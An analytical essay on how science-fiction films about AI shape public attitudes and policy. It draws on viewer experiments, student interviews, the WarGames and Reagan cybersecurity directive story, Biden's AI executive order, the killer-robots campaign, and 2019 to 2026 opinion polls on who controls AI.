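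The third experiment, with 293 students at one university, compared *The Hunger Games* with news reports of real and sometimes violent protests in Thailand. Students who had seen the fictional rebellion were a little more willing to justify violent protest than those who had seen the real one. The theory of absorption would predict this, because a news bulletin has no heroine and no climax. But the evidence here is weaker. Students who saw *The Hunger Games* rated violent protest and armed rebellion only about five points higher than students who had seen nothing, a gap that chance could explain. Jones and Paris also used one-tailed tests for these ratings, which look for a change only in the expected direction and so make it easier to get a significant result. However, only two of the 973 participants in the experiments guessed what they were about, so people were probably not just giving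 the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

*The Hunger Games* has no advanced AI, but its ruler has far too much power, so these experiments are the nearest thing to a test of stories about one person in control of a powerful AI. People who saw it did not trust politicians any less, although critics often accuse dystopian fiction of making audiences cynical. They did become more willing to excuse people who break the rules to stop a tyrant. If films about AI had the same effect, *The Final Reckoning* might make audiences more tolerant of men like Ethan Hunt but no more suspicious of AI companies. Nobody has tested this, and the effect may not last, since Jones and Paris measured it in the same session as they showed the clips.

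Even a lasting change in attitudes may not lead to action. In an article for Middlebury on dystopian stories and extremism, J. M. Berger writes that there are a staggering number of radical dystopian works, but only a handful can be said to have influenced political outcomes.

### Newer experiments with written stories

Some recent experiments test more directly whether a story about the future can change what people want governments to do. They have much larger samples than the studies by Appel and colleagues and by Jones and Paris, but they do not replicate those studies because they use short written stories instead of films.

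For *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues built an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives. The system writes an opening based on a participant's answers to questions about their circumstances. The participant then continues the story, and the system suggests a few words whenever they pause. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story began with a medical appointment that was 14 months away because the government had cut grants for training specialists. In the other, with 894 people, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the participant's day. Some people instead read an expert's story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

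Writing the personal story made the risk feel closer to people's own lives than reading the expert's story did. The difference was about the same in both experiments, enough to move an average reader of the expert's story to around the 64th percentile of that group. Changes in policy opinions were less predictable. Support for protecting satellites rose a good deal, but support for science funding rose only slightly compared with the expert's story and not significantly compared with the unrelated writing. The satellite experiment used a longer, more sensitive measure of policy opinions, which may explain part of this difference. The effects tended to be larger for people who knew little about the subject beforehand.

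Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked people how absorbed they had been. Those who were more absorbed held more supportive views, but the personal story made people more absorbed only to the extent that it made the risk feel close. Closeness explained most of the change in opinion that the researchers could trace. This counts against the idea that a film persuades people simply by absorbing them. Viewers can be absorbed in *Colossus* and never feel that a computer inside a mountain has anything to do with them. "With Folded Hands" might make the risk feel closer, because its machines move into an ordinary family's home.

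People can also come to feel that a risk is closer without changing their politics. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report on climate change or an AI-written letter from the future, presented as coming from either a stranger or the parent's own child, grown up. Both letters made parents more concerned for future generations than the report did, but neither had a detectable effect on their support for climate policy or on how much they gave to an environmental charity.

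What people read about AI can affect their support for it, at least in the short term. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found that Americans who read about AI as a form of social progress were more supportive of it than those who read about it as a Pandora's box. The phrase is so familiar that few readers probably think of the story behind it, in which one person releases something she can't put back. Because the finding compares the two descriptions only with each other, it is unclear whether one raised support or the other lowered it.

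### Films as a way of talking about AI

The best evidence that films supply ready-made examples comes from Vicsek and Pinter's interviews with 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23. They interviewed half of them between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the other half between October 2024 and February 2025. None of the students was studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely. Separately, they asked what the student actually expected to happen.

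The students described bad futures easily. One described everything in flames and people fighting robots, then said it was probably from a film whose title he had forgotten. Another, when asked for a distant bad future, said only, "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students used film titles in this way, assuming that the interviewer would fill in the rest. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted. Eight said it had not influenced them, though seven of those eight had mentioned it. One young man said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." He had presumably picked up the plot from jokes and conversation, as other students said they had.

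The good futures students described were vague and rather domestic, and sounded much like the present, with better healthcare, voice-controlled homes and robots that wash the dishes. Students mentioned only a few hopeful films or parts of films, including *Her*, which Altman has also treated as a model.

Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories. This is reasonable, but the interviews can't establish it. Disasters may be easier to describe because things happen in them, and one student pointed out that a world where everyone is satisfied offers little drama. An experiment could help test the explanation by giving some people a detailed hopeful story and then seeing whether they described good futures more fully than others did.

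The students' expectations were very different from what they could imagine. Only two regarded science fiction as highly realistic, and six dismissed it completely. The most common view was that films exaggerate a real problem. Many put the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away, so they could take a danger seriously without worrying about it today. A few found the films so relentlessly negative that they became more hopeful about AI.

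Vicsek and Pinter see a danger in this sophistication, because people may dismiss a real concern when it sounds like the plot of a film. A famous story makes a warning quick to explain, but someone who warns that one executive could gain control of a very powerful AI might get a knowing smile and a reference to *Ex Machina*.

By the second round of interviews, many students had used ChatGPT or similar tools and relied less on films. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some thought chatbots made the old films seem more plausible, while others thought using one showed how much the films exaggerated.

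Vicsek and Pinter list bad futures that include uprisings, machine dictatorships, people with nothing useful left to do, and loneliness. The tyrant is usually the machine, and the list has no billionaire or general with an obedient AI. This may be because the interviewers asked about AI and robots, not about their owners. It may also be because the best-known stories are about uprisings. People can use *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as shorthand for a machine revolt, but no film title works that way for a story about an AI's owner. "Big Brother" probably comes closest, although Orwell's ruler has no thinking machine.

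Sixty students in one city cannot represent even the Hungarian public. But nearly all their examples came from Hollywood and none was specifically Hungarian, so English-language films seem to be a source of such examples well beyond the countries that make them.

### An experiment nobody has done

*The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of English-language research up to 2025, concludes that the genre's influence is complex and depends heavily on context. Who controls the machine is part of that context, but none of the researchers discussed here changed it while keeping the rest of the story the same, so the effect of the single-controller plot itself has not been measured.

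Other studies have tested different ways of describing AI and its dangers. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants read articles that wrote about AI as if it were a person or a tool, while another group read warnings of large-scale disaster. Neuroscience News describes three experiments with 10,800 people on whether warnings about human extinction distract people from present harms such as bias. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a forum post about a study of how to describe those risks, reports that the most compelling account was an invented one about a single identifiable victim harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. A single person can evidently make a danger vivid, but the person in that account is a victim and doesn't control the AI.

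One viewer of *Terminator 3* may come away afraid of Skynet and another afraid of the general's power to switch it on, but both would tell a pollster that AI worries them. The first viewer might want machines that cannot disobey, which would not reassure the second.

Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose studying such questions by simulating a future technology, randomly assigning people to slightly different versions of that future, and measuring what they think and do. For the single-controller plot, a researcher could write three versions of a story as short as "Answer", giving the switch to one engineer, the head of a company or an elected committee while keeping the machine and the disaster the same. Readers would then answer separate questions about how dangerous AI is and who should be allowed to decide when to use it. A version with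 a happy ending, in which one trustworthy person takes control, would test whether guardian stories make people more comfortable with one-person rule.

Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that experimenters have avoided this kind of work because its validity is so doubtful. People may not know how they would react to a machine that does not exist. A single session also could not test cultivation, which is supposed to take years. Researchers would need to start following people before they had encountered any of these stories, and the student who had never seen *The Terminator* shows how hard such people would be to find.

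## When films reached presidents and campaigners

A film can matter because of one person who sees it. Ronald Reagan and Joe Biden each watched a film about a dangerous computer at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland. Reagan later signed a policy on computer security, and Biden signed one on AI. Journalists partly credited the films. The evidence that the films influenced these policies is fairly good in Reagan's case and thin in Biden's.

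### *WarGames* at Camp David

*WarGames*, in which a teenager dials into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war, opened on 3 June 1983. President Reagan saw it the next night, according to the Reagan Library's list of his film screenings. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, the screenwriter Lawrence Lasker recalls that the Reagans were old family friends who used to come to his parents' dinner parties. He says he saw Nancy Reagan in a motorcade shortly before the release, telephoned her office the next day and arranged the screening.

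Mark Weinberg, then an assistant press secretary, was in the room and remembers that everyone was quiet at the end until Nancy Reagan asked whether it could really happen. The president's doctor said it could, because he had done it himself, referring to the scene where the young hero uses the ring from a drinks can to work a payphone.

The following Wednesday, Reagan was discussing arms talks with his advisers and 16 members of Congress when he put down his notes and described the plot of *WarGames* in detail, while some of the lawmakers hid their smiles. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether somebody could break into the country's most sensitive computers. Vessey returned a week later and told him the problem was "much worse than you think". The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) reconstructed the scene in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a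 Hollywood Hack* from interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library.

The White House's *Briefing Papers for President's Scheduled Appointments* (1983) confirm the setting. They list Vessey as a participant and arms control as an agenda item, and a note names the 16 members of Congress who came. But they are not minutes, so the account of the exchange itself comes from people's memories. Weinberg also says that Reagan brought up the film with members of Congress, and there is no particular reason to doubt it.

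On 17 September 1984, fifteen months after the meeting, Reagan signed the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), a directive usually called NSDD-145. It warned that outsiders could easily intercept or enter computer and telephone systems, that foreign countries were already doing so extensively, and that terrorists and criminals could do the same.

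### What officials were already doing

Specialists had been worrying about computer break-ins since before the internet existed, a history missing from the popular account in which the film produced the directive. In April 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, warned that once many people could reach a computer from unprotected places, a skilled intruder could roam through it at will. Five years later the Defense Intelligence Agency asked for a security check on some of its databases. According to *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1999), an internal history of the National Security Agency (NSA), an attacker at a distant terminal took control of the whole system. The Defense Department opened a computer security centre in January 1981, more than two years before Reagan saw the film.

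Ware also helped to make *WarGames* plausible. Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, doubted that a military computer would accept calls from a public telephone line. Ware told them that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a line open. When the film prompted a question from the president, Vessey took it to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the NSA. Latham was an old friend of Ware's and already believed his warning.

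On 29 August 1983, less than three months after Reagan's question, a small group of officials met to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. Kenneth deGraffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened the group, and the NSA prepared the draft. A CIA official, forwarding a copy of *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), noted that including computers "significantly" changed the directive's scope and that the NSA's role was controversial. If *WarGames* altered the text, it most likely did so by prompting the addition of computers. But the official did not mention the film, and the NSA had its own reasons for wanting the extra authority.

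Johnson credits the directive to deGraffenreid, his colleagues and fears of Soviet spying, and does not mention *WarGames* in this account. He lists among the worries the exposure of John Walker, who sold American codes to the Soviet Union, but the authorities did not arrest him until eight months after Reagan signed the directive. Congress had also been pressing for something similar. Its auditors testified in the GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) that the directive broadly followed a House subcommittee's recommendations on sensitive information.

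The film probably drew the president's attention to a problem that experts had failed to bring to his level, and his interest may have made it easier to get a broad policy through the bureaucracy. Claims that films influenced him more than this are doubtful. Weinberg denies that they shaped Reagan's policies on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, saying that Reagan had formed his views long before. Reagan watched more than 300 films as president, and most of them seem to have only entertained him.

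### Biden and the Entity

Biden and his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*, a film released in July 2023 in which governments compete to command a rogue AI. On 30 October that year, Biden signed an executive order on AI. *Biden signing new AI order*, an Associated Press report (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), quotes Reed as saying that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about."

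Two days later, Hagy and Jones (2023) wrote in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden’s new order* that the film had helped to inspire the order. Reed had not said that; he had made a wry remark about a president who was already worried. Hagy and Jones also acknowledged that the order had been in the works for months and that it was unclear when Biden saw the film.

Much of the preparation for the order can't have depended on the Tom Cruise film. In June, before it opened, Biden met civil society advocates in a San Francisco hotel and told them to take as long as they needed. His science advisers and his cabinet each devoted parts of two meetings to AI. Reed said Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. Boak and O'Brien link those fakes directly to the order's plan to label material made by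 AI. Nobody has similarly linked the film to any clause, and Biden is not known to have asked an official to find out whether the Entity was possible.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to review what agencies had done under it and to undo anything that conflicted with his policy of removing barriers to American AI.

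### What the films feared and what the policies covered

| | *WarGames* and NSDD-145 | *Dead Reckoning* and Biden's order |
|---|---|---|
| Danger in the film | An intruder reaches a computer that controls nuclear missiles | An AI escapes, and governments want to command it |
| Main subjects of the policy | Interception and unauthorised access | Safety tests, technical standards, labels for AI-made content, fraud and civil rights |
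| Question it left open | Whether a computer should control the missiles | Who may decide to release a powerful AI |
| What became of it | Congress reduced the NSA's role in 1987 | Trump revoked it in 2025 |

Neither policy dealt directly with one person's control of a powerful machine. NSDD-145 was meant to keep intruders out. Even if it had worked perfectly in the world of *WarGames*, it would have stopped David Lightman at the telephone line but left the computer in charge of the missiles. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the screenwriters and partly inspired Lightman, says in MEL Magazine that both superpowers put more people back into the process after Reagan saw the film. The declassified text of NSDD-145 contains no such instruction.

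Computer security also protects whoever is authorized to give the orders. In *Ex Machina*, better locks would have kept Ava inside and left Nathan in power. A government can make a system very hard to break into without asking whether the person who controls it should have that control.

Biden's order came a little closer to limiting one person's control of a powerful AI. It required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government, which could sue a company that refused. A chief executive could no longer keep a dangerous experiment entirely private, as Tony Stark does in *Age of Ultron*. But he could still release the model after sharing the results, because the order gave officials no general power to stop him.

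The film also gives viewers little reason to think that telling the government is enough, since its officials want the Entity for themselves. The order's reporting rule treated the government as the safe party, although the order also called for a separate memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. The clearest objection to control by a few came from the American Civil Liberties Union, a lobbying group that had met with the White House about AI. The group's ReNika Moore told the Associated Press that it wanted algorithmic tools to "work for all of us and not just a few".

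### A dispute over one agency's power

Reagan's directive, NSDD-145, started its own argument about concentrated power. It made the director of the NSA the "National Manager" of computer and telecommunications security, with authority to test government systems and approve the standards they used. Kaplan describes the agency as in charge of every computer in the country, including private ones, but the directive's text is narrower. It offered businesses encouragement, advice and some help, and it barred the agency from examining another department's facilities without permission from that department's head.

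But critics had reason to expect the agency's role to grow. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, by the privacy organisation EPIC, records that a second directive, from Reagan's national security adviser John Poindexter, extended the NSA's authority to computers outside the government. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, did not want a spy agency to have that much say over civilian life. He promoted the Computer Security Act, which left national security systems with the NSA and gave the rest to the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian body. The president signed a revised version of the directive in July 1990, according to a letter from the National Security Council (1992).

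The directive's main committee did meet, although MEL Magazine says that privacy concerns prevented it from ever forming. Johnson calls it "the real player", with the NSA dominating it. Congress therefore divided a power that an agency was already using. That seldom happens in films about powerful computers, where the usual remedy is to find a better person or destroy the machine. Biden, by contrast, put his order into force by signing it, and another president ended it the same way.

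### How campaigners used science fiction

Reagan's directive left open whether a machine should be able to kill without a human decision. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that began its public work in 2013, took up that question. Opponents accused the campaign of borrowing its fears from Hollywood.

Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014) describes a May 2014 United Nations meeting on such weapons in Geneva, with 17 invited experts and delegates from 87 countries. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who sees a case for the weapons, complained there of the campaign's "pathos" and "hype". Film references also came from outside the campaign, as when Nils Melzer, an expert from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, began his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2*.

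Charli Carpenter, who later surveyed Americans about these weapons with Kevin Young, studied the campaign for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She interviewed leading activists at length and took part in important campaign events as an observer. She argued that scholars of international relations often assert that popular culture affects policy but seldom investigate whether it does. She was interested in "constitutive" effects, in which a story helps form the ideas people use to understand an issue, even if it never changes anyone's vote.

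While the project was under way, Carpenter also reported in *Friday Nerd Blegging* that most of the science fiction in the debate came from the press and independent bloggers, and that campaign organisations used less of it. Her conversations with activists suggested that they had adopted the phrase "killer robots" mainly to interest the media, which it did, and kept their more detailed arguments for long reports.

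The campaign's organisers didn't avoid films altogether. Carpenter's study cites two pieces from 2014 by Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator. One, on the campaign's website, is titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", and the other, for Human Rights Watch, warns that science fiction may become reality. The organisers seem to have used a familiar film when it helped them get a hearing, but not as the basis of their case for a ban.

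Carpenter noticed that the films were also useful because people who disagreed sharply about the weapons could still make the same jokes about robots. The jokes made the argument a little less heated and reminded both sides that they had something in common. Other people feared that the jokes would make a serious subject easy to dismiss.

The accusation of scaremongering has weak support. In Young and Carpenter's survey experiment, calling the weapons "killer robots" made no significant difference to public opposition, and according to Good Authority, an earlier analysis had found the same. But the experiment tested the effect of a phrase, and could not rule out that decades of films had influenced everyone who took part.

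The campaign's central demand is for human control, which need not be shared. A general who personally approved every shot fired by a robot army would satisfy a rule that a human must decide, but there would be no soldier to refuse his order, as the officer in the silo does in *WarGames*. A ban on autonomous weapons addresses the fear in stories where machines rise up, but it might do almost nothing about the fear in stories where one person controls them.

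### Whether frightening films lead to bad laws

Some legal critics of AI regulation argue that films may have made lawmakers and voters too ready to accept a pause in AI development, a legal moratorium or a federal agency that licenses advanced systems. For decades, audiences have watched computers and robots rebel and kill people, and research suggests that such stories encourage a negative view of AI. The critics warn that licensing may slow innovation and make a country's companies less competitive, and that a temporary ban may be hard to lift because people tend to prefer existing arrangements. They say lawmakers should allow for the distorting influence of science fiction before deciding anything.

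The first step is open to doubt. The American surveys found that people who watch a lot of science fiction tend to be more favourable to AI, although they are more hostile to armed robots. People may also support licensing for reasons unrelated to *The Terminator*. Officials have heard from scientists and company heads as well as screenwriters, and an argument's resemblance to a film plot does not make it wrong.

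The point about temporary measures is stronger, but it depends on the kind of measure. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, but executive orders are easy to revoke, and *WarGames* also influenced more durable legislation. Kevin Bankston, a technology and privacy lawyer, says in MEL Magazine that congressional committees watched clips from the film while considering the first federal laws against hacking, and treated it as a realistic picture of the threat. Those laws, passed in 1984, led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main federal law against hacking. Lewis, who had done some of the things Lightman does, calls the act "something of a joke", though his opinion doesn't prove that the law is bad.

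*WarGames* is also the best reply to the criticism, because the weakness it showed was real. Ware had described it in a 1967 paper, but it was the film that reached the president. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, uses the term "WarGames Effect" for cases where scientists advise film-makers to show the public a frightening future that people still have time to prevent. His other examples include *Contagion* (2011), which the virus expert Ian Lipkin worked on, and the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* (both 1998), whose advisers hoped that people would stop laughing at the danger.

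This defence works only when the film has identified a real weakness, and experts are not neutral judges of whether it has. Kirby says many of the scientists he studied wanted to scare the public into giving money or political support to their causes. In Reagan's case, the officials who confirmed the danger came from the NSA's own circle, and the agency gained authority from the directive that followed. Still, Reagan responded sensibly to a frightening film by asking whether it was true. His question had a technical answer that Latham could give within days. It is much harder to check whether one person could take control of a future AI, and officials would find no expert who, like Latham, had already seen it happen.

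The attention a film brings to an issue can also fade quickly. In *Dark Territory*, his history of cyber warfare, Kaplan writes that computer security disappeared from high-level politics after Congress objected to the NSA's new powers. It returned about a dozen years later, after a series of real computer break-ins during Bill Clinton's presidency. Senior officials were shocked to find the country so vulnerable, and did not remember NSDD-145, if they had ever heard of it.

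## What people say about who controls AI

Reagan and Biden could each ask officials about a film that worried them, but most people's views on AI reach a government through opinion polls, if at all. Pollsters rarely bring up films. They have asked many thousands of people, most of them Americans, whether they trust the companies and governments in charge of AI, and have found widespread distrust. Hardly any pollsters have asked whether people fear control by one person, so that is much harder to tell.

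### A British survey built on fictional themes

One survey, *Scary Robots* (2019), tested public reactions to hopes and fears taken from fiction. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal had found four pairs of them in stories about intelligent machines. With Kate Coughlan, they turned all eight into sentences beginning "AI might" and asked an online panel of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom for their reactions.

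Each hope is paired with a fear that it may turn into. People who want to live forever (immortality) may become more machine than human (inhumanity). Machines that do people's chores (ease) may also take their jobs (obsolescence). A perfect artificial friend (gratification) may replace human company (alienation). A country that builds smarter weapons (dominance) may end up with computers that are more powerful than anyone (uprising).

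| Hope or fear | Had heard of it | Concerned about it | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 30% |

More people were concerned about machines becoming more powerful than us (45 percent) than about AI strengthening military power (34 percent). This is weak evidence that people fear an uprising more than a person who controls AI, because the military statement referred to "our military power", which put the AI on the respondents' own side, and didn't describe anyone in particular giving the orders. Even so, twice as many people were concerned about stronger military power as were excited about it. The researchers suggest that some may have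 felt they had no control over what their armed forces did. Respondents also thought smarter weapons were more likely than an uprising.

Most respondents (61.8 percent) disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some explained that they were too old for anyone to listen to them, and others that nothing could stop the technology. About 30 percent said that nobody wanted their views, including one who wrote, "Who is going to ask me?"

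Several respondents also saw business, researchers or government as being in charge. One expected companies to go ahead whatever individuals thought. About 30 percent felt shut out because they lacked technical knowledge, and one asked when scientists had ever listened to the public. Others named politicians, though one respondent wrote, "Our governments are too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence." The researchers quote no answer that names an individual.

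The researchers wondered whether this powerlessness came from the way stories and news reports portray AI research, since fiction about science tends to centre on individual scientists. Their results give the idea little support. Feeling powerless was unrelated to which of the eight ideas people had already heard of, and only 14 respondents mentioned fiction in their written answers.

All these findings describe one country before ChatGPT was released. A quarter of the people who tried to define AI mentioned robots, and probably few of them could have named the head of an AI company.

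### Distrust in the United States in 2026

Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* describes a July 2026 YouGov poll of 1,275 American adults. Seventy-one percent said large technology companies had too much power, and 2 percent said they had too little. Fewer than one in five trusted those companies to manage the development and deployment of AI. Nearly half trusted none of the groups listed in the poll, which also included small businesses, state and local officials, Congress and the Trump administration.

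The Little Tech Association, a trade group with about 200 members that speaks for small technology companies against large ones, paid for the poll. Its director took the results as a call for "competition, not consolidation". But the results did not especially favor small companies either, since the respondents who trusted nobody could have chosen small businesses.

Other pollsters have found similar distrust. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27 percent of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. Trust is still slightly higher than in 2023 and 2024, but among adults under 30 it fell from 30 to 20 percent in a year. Gallup's question covers every business, including banks that use chatbots, so it only roughly measures opinion of the companies building the most powerful AI. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September asked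 about AI companies, and 73 percent of respondents worried that these companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

People's suspicion has also shifted from the government to technology companies. In June 2026, 52 percent of registered voters thought "Big Tech" was a greater threat to the country's future than "big government", and 47 percent thought the opposite, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. In 2019, 35 percent chose Big Tech and 58 percent chose big government. With about 1,000 people in the sample, Big Tech's five-point lead in 2026 could be chance, but the 28-point change in the margin since 2019 is too large to be chance. Because the question forced a choice, part of that change may have come from voters who worry less about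 the government than they did in 2019.

Many Americans want AI development to slow down. In the *July Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026), 68 percent of 1,776 registered voters said that the United States should slow it until there are stronger safeguards. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports on an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In that poll, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, and about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

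The main dangers voters named in the Harris poll were job losses (41 percent) and AI's electricity use (30 percent). Someone could want AI slowed or paused for either reason without objecting to the people in charge, or even having an opinion about Sam Altman.

Questions about representation give better evidence of how people see control of AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 5 percent of adults believed that the people or organisations leading AI development represented their interests. Forty-seven percent said they did not, and 46 percent did not know enough to say. Those who said they knew a great deal about AI were the most likely to feel unrepresented, at 64 percent, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the feeling. In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), 78.4 percent felt they had little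 or no say in how companies and government develop and regulate AI. The British figure of 61.8 percent came from a different question in a different country, so the gap between the two figures doesn't prove that people have become more resigned.

Fox News, however, found that 79 percent of voters believed they controlled technology and 20 percent believed it controlled them, the same as nearly 30 years ago. Both results could be true if people were thinking of their own phones when they answered Fox News and of companies and governments when they answered Verasight.

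### Polls in other countries

International pollsters have asked more about governments than about technology companies. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports a survey of 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income countries. In the typical country, 43 percent trusted China to regulate AI effectively, 35 percent trusted the United States and 34 percent the European Union.

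A year earlier, Pew had asked the same questions in 25 other countries and found the opposite order. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports typical trust levels of 53 percent for the European Union, 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. The results probably differ more because the surveys covered different countries than because people changed their minds. People's answers also seem to depend partly on how they feel about the foreign power, rather than on AI. Among Peruvians who liked China, 57 percent trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26 percent of those who did not.

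In half of the 12 countries, people trusted their own government more than any of these powers. In Pakistan and Bangladesh, about 8 in 10 trusted their country to regulate AI. Americans were almost evenly divided about theirs in 2025, with 44 percent trusting it and 47 percent not. Distrust of everyone in charge is therefore not a universal response to AI, although someone who studies mainly American films and polls could easily think it is.

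In spring 2024, a majority in each of 11 richer countries surveyed favoured an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Support ranged from about 60 percent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 percent in the United Kingdom, according to Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026). ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that in a King's College London survey, two-thirds of the British public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, and 41 percent were afraid of AI.

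An independent authority is close to the opposite of a single controller, because it is meant to be able to say no. But people may want an independent authority for AI without fearing a lone owner, just as they might want one for medicines or banks.

### Questions about named people

The news channel CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab came closest to asking about one person's control. They gave more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 the names of nine executives and asked whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, was the least trusted, with 81 percent saying they did not trust him. The figures were 71 percent for Mark Zuckerberg, 70 for Elon Musk and 69 for Altman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, but only 35 percent trusted him. Dario Amodei has called for limits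 on his own industry, but more than two-thirds distrusted him too, according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026).

These answers fit an owner story because the respondents objected to particular people, but they do not show that anyone objects to the position those people hold. A young man who distrusts Altman might be happy to see someone better replace him, which is how a guardian story ends.

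Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll that asked voters who should oversee AI. The technology industry was chosen by 28 percent, state governments by 26 percent, Congress by 24 percent and the president by only 11 percent. The president's low share might reflect a dislike of leaving AI to one person, or simply a dislike of Donald Trump. Ten months later, 67 percent of adults in the Associated Press poll disapproved of his handling of AI.

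Political groups have paid for polls with questions that cast one side as the villain. Alex Bores, whom the AI industry opposed when he ran for Congress, started an organisation that commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that voters in both parties thought the American public should decide the future of AI, not billionaires in Silicon Valley. That wording favours the public, since few people would choose billionaires over themselves. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about.

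Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that 65 percent of people in competitive congressional districts agreed with a statement that AI chief executives belong to "a corrupt elite", sell harmful and addictive products, and manipulate politics, while 22 percent preferred a kinder description. Because the statement combined several charges, we can't tell which of them people were endorsing.

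None of these pollsters asked whether one person, however trustworthy, should be able to start or command a very powerful AI without anyone else's consent.

### From ticket sales to public fears

The continued popularity of stories about one person with a world-changing machine could help fill this gap, if it shows that audiences fear such a person. J. M. Tyree's view that recent technology films reflect worry about a powerful few is a careful version of this argument. The argument works only if people go to these films because the story matches a fear they already had, and if that fear is of the person rather than the machine.

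Ticket sales are poor evidence of public fear, because many people go to *Mission: Impossible* for the stunts. The American surveys of science fiction viewers found that the people who watch the most are, if anything, more positive about AI than others, which would be surprising if fear drew them to it.

Audiences can also choose only from the films that studios make and release. Amazon developed *Artificial* and then gave it up. If no other distributor had bought the film, its absence from cinemas would not have been evidence of what the public feared. Isabella Hermann's account of fictional AI implies that drama needs individuals. If it does, films will show a lone controller whether or not audiences are worried about one.

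Audiences probably prefer stories that touch on something they care about, but the size of a film's audience doesn't show how many people have a particular fear. In *Scary Robots*, obsolescence and alienation each concerned 51 percent of people, more than an uprising did, and obsolescence was the idea that most people had heard of. Yet Hollywood has made a series of *Terminator* films about a machine uprising and nothing on that scale about obsolescence.

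### Fear of the machine and fear of its owner

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the best direct comparison of the two fears. It is a survey of 2,000 American adults, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems far better than the best humans at almost every mental task, and then rated six risks as reasons not to develop it. The survey also scored them on how much they knew about what AI can already do. The table shows how many thought each of three risks was a good reason.

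| Risk | All adults | High knowledge | Low knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes impossible to control | 66% | 77% | 52% |
| Humanity may become extinct | 66% | 79% | 48% |
| Power gathers in whoever creates the technology | 65% | 75% | 48% |

On this evidence, as many people worry about who controls a powerful AI as about an AI uprising. Concentration of power, where one person or a few make decisions that affect many, worries as many people as extinction does. But respondents did not have to choose between the risks, and all six scored between 61 and 66 percent. The figures may therefore reflect a general unease about superhuman AI rather than two separate fears. Respondents had also read in the description that critics saw extreme risks.

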